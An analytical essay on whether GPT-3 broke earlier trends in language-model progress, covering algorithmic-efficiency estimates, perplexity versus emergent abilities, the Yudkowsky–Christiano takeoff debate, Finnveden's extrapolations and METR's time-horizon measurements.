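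In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption of steady progress. They tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing the methods directly, swapping out individual components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights during training). Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, were worth only 7.9 times as much compute at this small scale, compared with 21.7 times if the separate gains are multiplied.

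Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3 nats per token, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. When they extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gap is 352 times even for a transformer with older components. Changes made to transformers after 2017, however, helped by about the same factor at every size they tested.

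They estimate that all methods together contributed a factor of 3,360 by 2023, about one-sixth of Ho and colleagues' figure. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that factor on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, which was too late to help GPT-2 or GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues found a smaller and more stable advantage for transformers, equivalent to 8.4 times as much compute at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 times at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to them, but the closest number in Ho and colleagues' paper is 61, which comes from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 comparison of translation systems. The results probably differ partly because Ho and colleagues' formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage, whatever its size. They also tested a version with separate scaling for transformers,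 and it predicted held-out scores no better. But many of their models were trained on small benchmark datasets, where transformers have little opportunity to outperform other architectures. On Penn Treebank, for example, Transformer-XL only matched an LSTM of similar size.

If the gap widens with scale, the biggest improvement in method came before GPT-2. That timing fits the faster progress after the start of 2017 and Baevski and Auli's jump on WikiText-103 in 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that other changes to the core learning method have added perhaps another factor of ten since 2018, only part of which could have come by May 2020.

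Dividing the gains of 2018 to 2020 between compute and methods also becomes harder. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would only match a transformer trained with 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one-fourteenth of what BERT-Large used. Someone extrapolating from LSTMs would therefore have badly underestimated GPT-3, even knowing its compute in advance. A developer who trained the same transformer design with more compute every year would appear to be inventing better methods if its models were compared with LSTMs, but not if they were compared with earlier transformers.

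The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have put little work into scaling up LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* objected that the component tests used an even smaller transformer, of about three million parameters. Similar changes had improved efficiency about three times as much in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed earlier research and also found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

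Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a separate statistical problem. Developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If those with better methods train larger models, a fit like Ho and colleagues' underestimates how much of the gain came from methods, and if they train smaller models, it overestimates it. OpenAI trained unusually large models, so the small share attributed to methods in GPT-2 and GPT-3 could be too low, but the pooled scores alone aren't enough to tell.

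Anson Ho, the lead author of the pooled analysis, has accepted much of the criticism. His Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the existing estimates extremely uncertain and says that relaxing some of their assumptions could change them by almost a factor of ten. It also says that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that work better at scale, and that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

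Better data could have contributed to GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2, since OpenAI changed the training mixture. Li and colleagues compared web datasets in a 2024 paper that Gundlach and colleagues cite. For most of the older datasets, the compute a model needed to reach the same performance varied by no more than a factor of three. On OpenAI's curve, a threefold gain in efficiency lowers loss by about 5%, while the roughly 260-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 lowers it by 23%.

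## Whether a smooth perplexity trend answers the question

Perplexity trends show how early GPT-3 reached its skill at text prediction, but not what a model with a given perplexity can do. On most of the tasks OpenAI tested, GPT-3 scored about as well as its smaller versions suggested it would. Arithmetic was the clearest exception. Accuracy on three-digit addition was under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter one, and nobody seems to have forecast that jump. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates such jumps, but it probably doesn't explain all of this one. It is harder to say whether GPT-3's abilities broke a trend over time, because many of OpenAI's tests were new.

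### The 2021 exchange

The dispute grew out of a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest economic importance to transforming the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how abrupt takeoff will be. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a powerful enough system changes everything at once. Both saw GPT-3 as evidence about takeoff, and Christiano wrote that it was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied.

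Barnett cited Penn Treebank results in support of Christiano and estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress on that benchmark. He claimed only that someone who forecast AI in 2018 by extending charts would have expected a model with roughly GPT-3's measured performance within a few years. He knew of nobody who had predicted in 2018 what a model of a given size would be able to do, but he considered that a different and far more specific question.

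Gwern Branwen, a writer known for arguing that larger models would keep gaining abilities, replied that the more specific question is the one that matters, because most people care about perplexity only as a sign of what a model can do. The Penn Treebank chart doesn't show the score at which a model can write programs, learn a task from a few examples or break into computers. He argued that OpenAI's researchers may have had faith in scale, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters. He added that if a two-year lead on a straight line is so informative, someone should be able to list the abilities that the next two years will bring.

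He also explained how loss could fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly. The overall curve may be the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, each of which is flat, then steep, then flat again, so a jump in one can barely change the total. For example, suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among the ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.30 nats on that token, to being nearly certain of the right one. Its average loss falls by only 0.00023 nats. On OpenAI's curve of loss against compute, doubling GPT-3's compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, roughly 250 times as much.

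Barnett replied that he found it suspicious that the supposed jump was in something hard to measure, when the easily measured quantity had moved smoothly. He pointed out that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other scores, and that Google had found a nearly linear relationship between its chatbot Meena's perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. He accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might jump while perplexity improved smoothly, but he expected these to be rarer than abilities that improved gradually. He also thought the lack of forecasts of GPT-3's abilities would count against people who extrapolate trends only if they had predicted that those abilities would not appear. Gwern himself had said that GPT-3 was important because it showed that the trends continued, which is what people who extrapolate trends would expect.

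Christiano objected that Gwern was attacking a position few people hold, because people usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about rather than perplexity. He thought the graphs of both showed that trends had continued and that pessimists had been wrong to expect them to break. He offered to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or any other quantity, and asked Yudkowsky to name in advance an abrupt change that Christiano would consider unlikely.

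Yudkowsky answered that the important events are milestones, and that smooth curves don't show where they occur. GPT-3 became useful through prompts alone, without retraining, but that is hard to turn into a bet beforehand. In the debate itself, he had argued that people can always find precursors in hindsight. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, for example, was a precursor to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right measure will see the same steady growth in both years.

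Another participant said that settling the matter would take a trend with a known threshold, and gave Go as an example. Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, give a trend for Go programs, and the ratings of human professionals can be drawn on the same chart as a horizontal line. Programs start beating professionals abruptly, but a forecaster could have predicted the year from the chart. Penn Treebank had no such line because nobody knew which perplexity corresponded to a useful product.

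One commenter defended Barnett's position better than he did, by comparing perplexity with the falling price of transistors. People couldn't tell from that trend when someone would build a smartphone, but they could tell that computing had a long way to go and that large effects were coming. Similarly, a perplexity trend can show that GPT-3 will probably have new abilities without showing which ones. This claim is weaker than what Barnett's critics demanded, but it is still useful.

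### GPT-3's scores by model size

The eight sizes of GPT-3 model make it possible to test these arguments on tasks other than text prediction. Brown and colleagues averaged the scores on 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rose faster. They warned that this average was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself, and it hides very different patterns:

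| Measure | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, few-shot | About 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition, few-shot | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction, few-shot | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication, few-shot | Under 10% | 29.2% |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Reversing the letters of a word, few-shot | About 0% | 0.4% |
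| People's accuracy at telling the model's news articles from real ones | 55% | 52% |

Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems, so chance cannot explain changes this large. Memorization is also unlikely, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. Even with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did much better than any of the smaller models did with examples.

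Scores on other tasks barely improved. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, though 67% of the time GPT-3 could remove random punctuation inserted between the letters. Both tasks are awkward for a model that reads fragments of words instead of letters. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. On ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, the smaller models were near chance and GPT-3 was only slightly above it. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool earlier language models, which probably made the test unusually hard for GPT-3 too.

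The news test comes closest to the easily measured, meaningful ability that Barnett had asked for. About 80 people per model tried to tell real articles of about 200 words from generated ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model, 62% with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is close to GPT-2 in size, and 52% with GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy declined unevenly across the models but did not drop suddenly with GPT-3. However, people were already close to guessing with the 13-billion-parameter model, so the test could hardly have shown a jump between that model and GPT-3.

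Whether a model reaches a milestone can also depend on how researchers run the test. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. College applicants averaged 57%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several, so it beat the average applicant only when it was given examples.

### Whether GPT-3 seemed like a jump at the time

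Many readers were unimpressed when the GPT-3 paper appeared. In *GPT-3*, a post subtitled "a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist (2020) called the model just a bigger GPT-2. A heavy user of GPT-2, he thought it had been the real advance because it showed what a much larger transformer could do when few people knew. In his view, GPT-3 showed this again at a larger scale. He considered its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, only fair, and noted that on one of the paper's charts, extra examples in the prompt helped little after the first.

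He also questioned what the arithmetic results meant. The prompt contained 50 solved problems, but a model that can add should not need that many to recognize addition. If the examples only remind GPT-3 of a skill it already has, the test is weak evidence about whether it can learn from examples. Learning an arbitrary system of rules from a prompt would be remarkable, but ordinary addition is a poor way to show it. He was more interested in a test where GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word and used it correctly in a sentence. Brown and colleagues gave that test little attention and tried only a few words.

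In the discussion of his post, nostalgebraist argued that scores on many tasks had levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below those of fine-tuned models. From the same charts, another reader listed eight tasks on which performance had been flat or erratic before suddenly improving. On two of them, the SuperGLUE tests BoolQ and CB, the improvement came only at the largest model size. Nostalgebraist thought most of the eight looked like noise. He was probably right to be cautious about CB, because its development set has only 56 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of almost seven points. But noise doesn't explain the improvement in arithmetic, which was also on the list.

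Opinion of GPT-3 changed within months. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that people who tried the model through OpenAI's paid interface were impressed, and that researchers began to say its results had been obvious all along. He had argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that benchmark graphs give a poor feel for what GPT-3 is like to work with. nostalgebraist later withdrew some of his criticism but stood by most of it. He accepted that knowing what happens when a model becomes so much larger was valuable, even if nothing especially new happens. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice, and the release of OpenAI's interface surprised him.

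nostalgebraist's surprise supports Yudkowsky's point about milestones. He understood the technology well and had expected the scaling trends to continue, but he did not foresee the product. His example also weakens the idea that GPT-3 was an obvious break, since an expert could read all the scores and see earlier trends continuing.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Lukas Finnveden tested the gradual view more systematically in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* in late 2020. He plotted task scores against each model's loss on held-out text, which is close to the chart Gwern said was missing. He didn't plot scores against model size because the smaller models had trained on more text than was efficient, which made them unusually good compared with the largest. A chart by size would therefore understate how much models improve when developers increase size and training text together.

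His method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on other tasks, however they reached that loss. He then put different tests on one scale:

normalized score = (score − score from guessing) / (maximum score − score from guessing)

On a hypothetical test where guessing gives 25% and the maximum is 95%, a score of 60% becomes 0.5 because it is halfway between the two. Where researchers had measured human performance, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it. He found no good figure for translation, so he guessed. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and weighted the categories equally in the average.

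The weighting matters because ten of the benchmarks are arithmetic tests, while the average category has about four and a half benchmarks. If all ten are among OpenAI's 42 accuracy benchmarks, arithmetic alone raised the few-shot average by at least seven points between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Finnveden's average, which gives arithmetic only one-eleventh of the weight, speeds up much less at the end. Weighting categories equally is also odd, though, because it counts SAT analogies as much as all eight SuperGLUE tests combined.

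Most categories improved at similar rates and followed roughly straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of loss. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI. Finnveden concluded that GPT-3 did not particularly break or accelerate the trend set by the smaller models. He interpreted arithmetic and unscrambling words as narrow tricks that become easy once a model has learned them, so he expected broad abilities to improve more smoothly. That is plausible, but an important ability might also turn out to be narrow, in which case it might not improve smoothly.

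Finnveden acknowledged that researchers had chosen these benchmarks to be hard but not hopeless for the language models of the time, which makes similar rates of improvement more likely. Like OpenAI's compute curve, his chart covers only one family of models, so it cannot show a break from earlier ones. He also noted that a sudden increase in spending can still cause a sudden increase in performance, and GPT-3 was arguably an example.

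In 2023 Finnveden tested the extrapolation against GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of his more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than he expected on grade-school science questions, worse on two other tests and about as expected on the fourth. Its average across the four was on the trend, though four tests are not many, and by then his curves also used results from Google's PaLM.

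### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave Gwern's observation a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of their main examples. They put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, but Brown and colleagues report accuracy still under 10% at that size, so where an ability appears depends on how much accuracy counts as having it.

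Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the power of the number of digits:

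| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right, three digits | Whole answer right, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Accuracy per digit rises fairly evenly down the table, while accuracy on five-digit answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size when they gave credit for partly correct answers. They also found that larger test sets revealed small but real success in models that had seemed to fail completely, so a score of zero on a short test may only mean that the test had too few questions.

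The same reasoning can be applied to Brown and colleagues' results. If answers have three digits, an exact-match score under 10% corresponds to less than 46% per digit, and GPT-3's 80.2% on addition corresponds to about 93%. Scoring by digit therefore reduces the rise from at least eightfold to at least twofold. That is much smaller but still steep compared with LAMBADA accuracy, which rose by only five points between the same two models. The calculation is rough because digits are not independent when the model has to carry.

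The gap between model sizes may explain some of the remaining jump. GPT-3 has thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest model, and OpenAI trained nothing in between, so accuracy could have climbed gradually across that range without anyone seeing it. For users the change was still abrupt, because they went from models that could rarely add three-digit numbers to one that usually could. If developers increase compute quickly enough, they can cross the steep part of an S-shaped curve in one step.

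Exact match is also often the score that matters, since a bookkeeper has little use for a total with 93% of its digits right. Partial credit is more useful to forecasters, who can use a smooth per-digit score to estimate when whole answers will become reliable, but they have to know beforehand which task matters and how its parts combine. This is like drawing the line for human professionals on the Go chart. Someone could have done it for arithmetic before 2020, but it would be much harder for an ability such as running a business, which has no agreed list of parts.

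### Predicting task scores from loss

Later research has partly answered Gwern's question about which abilities appear at which loss. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text. Models with equal loss performed about equally well on other tasks, which supports Finnveden's main assumption. On some tasks, however, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold. This happened even with a continuous score, so the choice of score doesn't explain every threshold. The thresholds apply only to models with the same training text and tokenizer, so a Penn Treebank chart that mixes systems from different laboratories can't show where they are.

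Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested whether curves fitted to smaller models could predict the scores of larger ones. Aggregate scores were moderately predictable from compute. Scores on individual tasks were less predictable, though the forecasts still beat a simple baseline. GPT-3 shows the same pattern, with a fairly regular trend in its average score and surprises on particular tasks.

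Nicholas Lourie and colleagues were more pessimistic in their 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed published data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found that a simple linear law fitted well in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend completely. These results suggest that highly irregular relationships, which Barnett had expected to be hard to find, are common for individual tasks, although a poor linear fit can come from noise or a gentle bend as well as from a sudden jump.

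### Naming a jump in advance

Christiano's challenge was fair, because anyone can call an event a surprise or a continuation after it has happened. He and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score.

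On their final figures, that result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence. Christiano had calculated that such bets would settle the argument slowly. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, the evidence would favour him by a factor of two if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5 if one did. He also said that the Olympiad forecast was hard to derive from a trend, because theorem proving had received little investment and had few benchmarks to extrapolate from. The bet therefore tested his general judgment more than the reliability of smooth trends.

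Gwern's record shows that milestones are hard to predict even for someone who expects them. In 2022 he forecast further abrupt gains in ability, but he also expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success had pushed those companies to release their models. By his account, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient interface would be. That milestone depended on product design and public reaction as well as ability, so even a perfect chart of ability against loss would not have shown when it would happen.

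### METR's time horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3

A more recent measure comes closer to practical ability than perplexity does. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software. They then estimated each AI model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. To include older models, they added tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds.

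GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds and GPT-3's about nine. Across models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 4.4-fold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from two seconds to just under nine, so GPT-3 is almost exactly on trend.

This agreement is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. METR measured both models years after their release and fitted the line to them along with their successors. It used davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, in place of GPT-3. The estimates also rely on very short tasks, such as choosing the right file from a list, which have little in common with the hours-long programming tasks at the other end of the scale.

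METR's time-horizon series also begins with GPT-2, so it can't show whether GPT-2 broke an earlier trend. Time horizons could have been doubling every two years before 2019 and much faster afterwards, and the chart would look the same. GPT-2 is the only point before GPT-3, and a single point isn't enough to calculate a rate. Testing for a break would require time horizons for the LSTMs and early transformers that held the perplexity records before 2019. Many of those models could only continue newspaper or encyclopedia text, and would probably have scored close to zero on METR's tasks.
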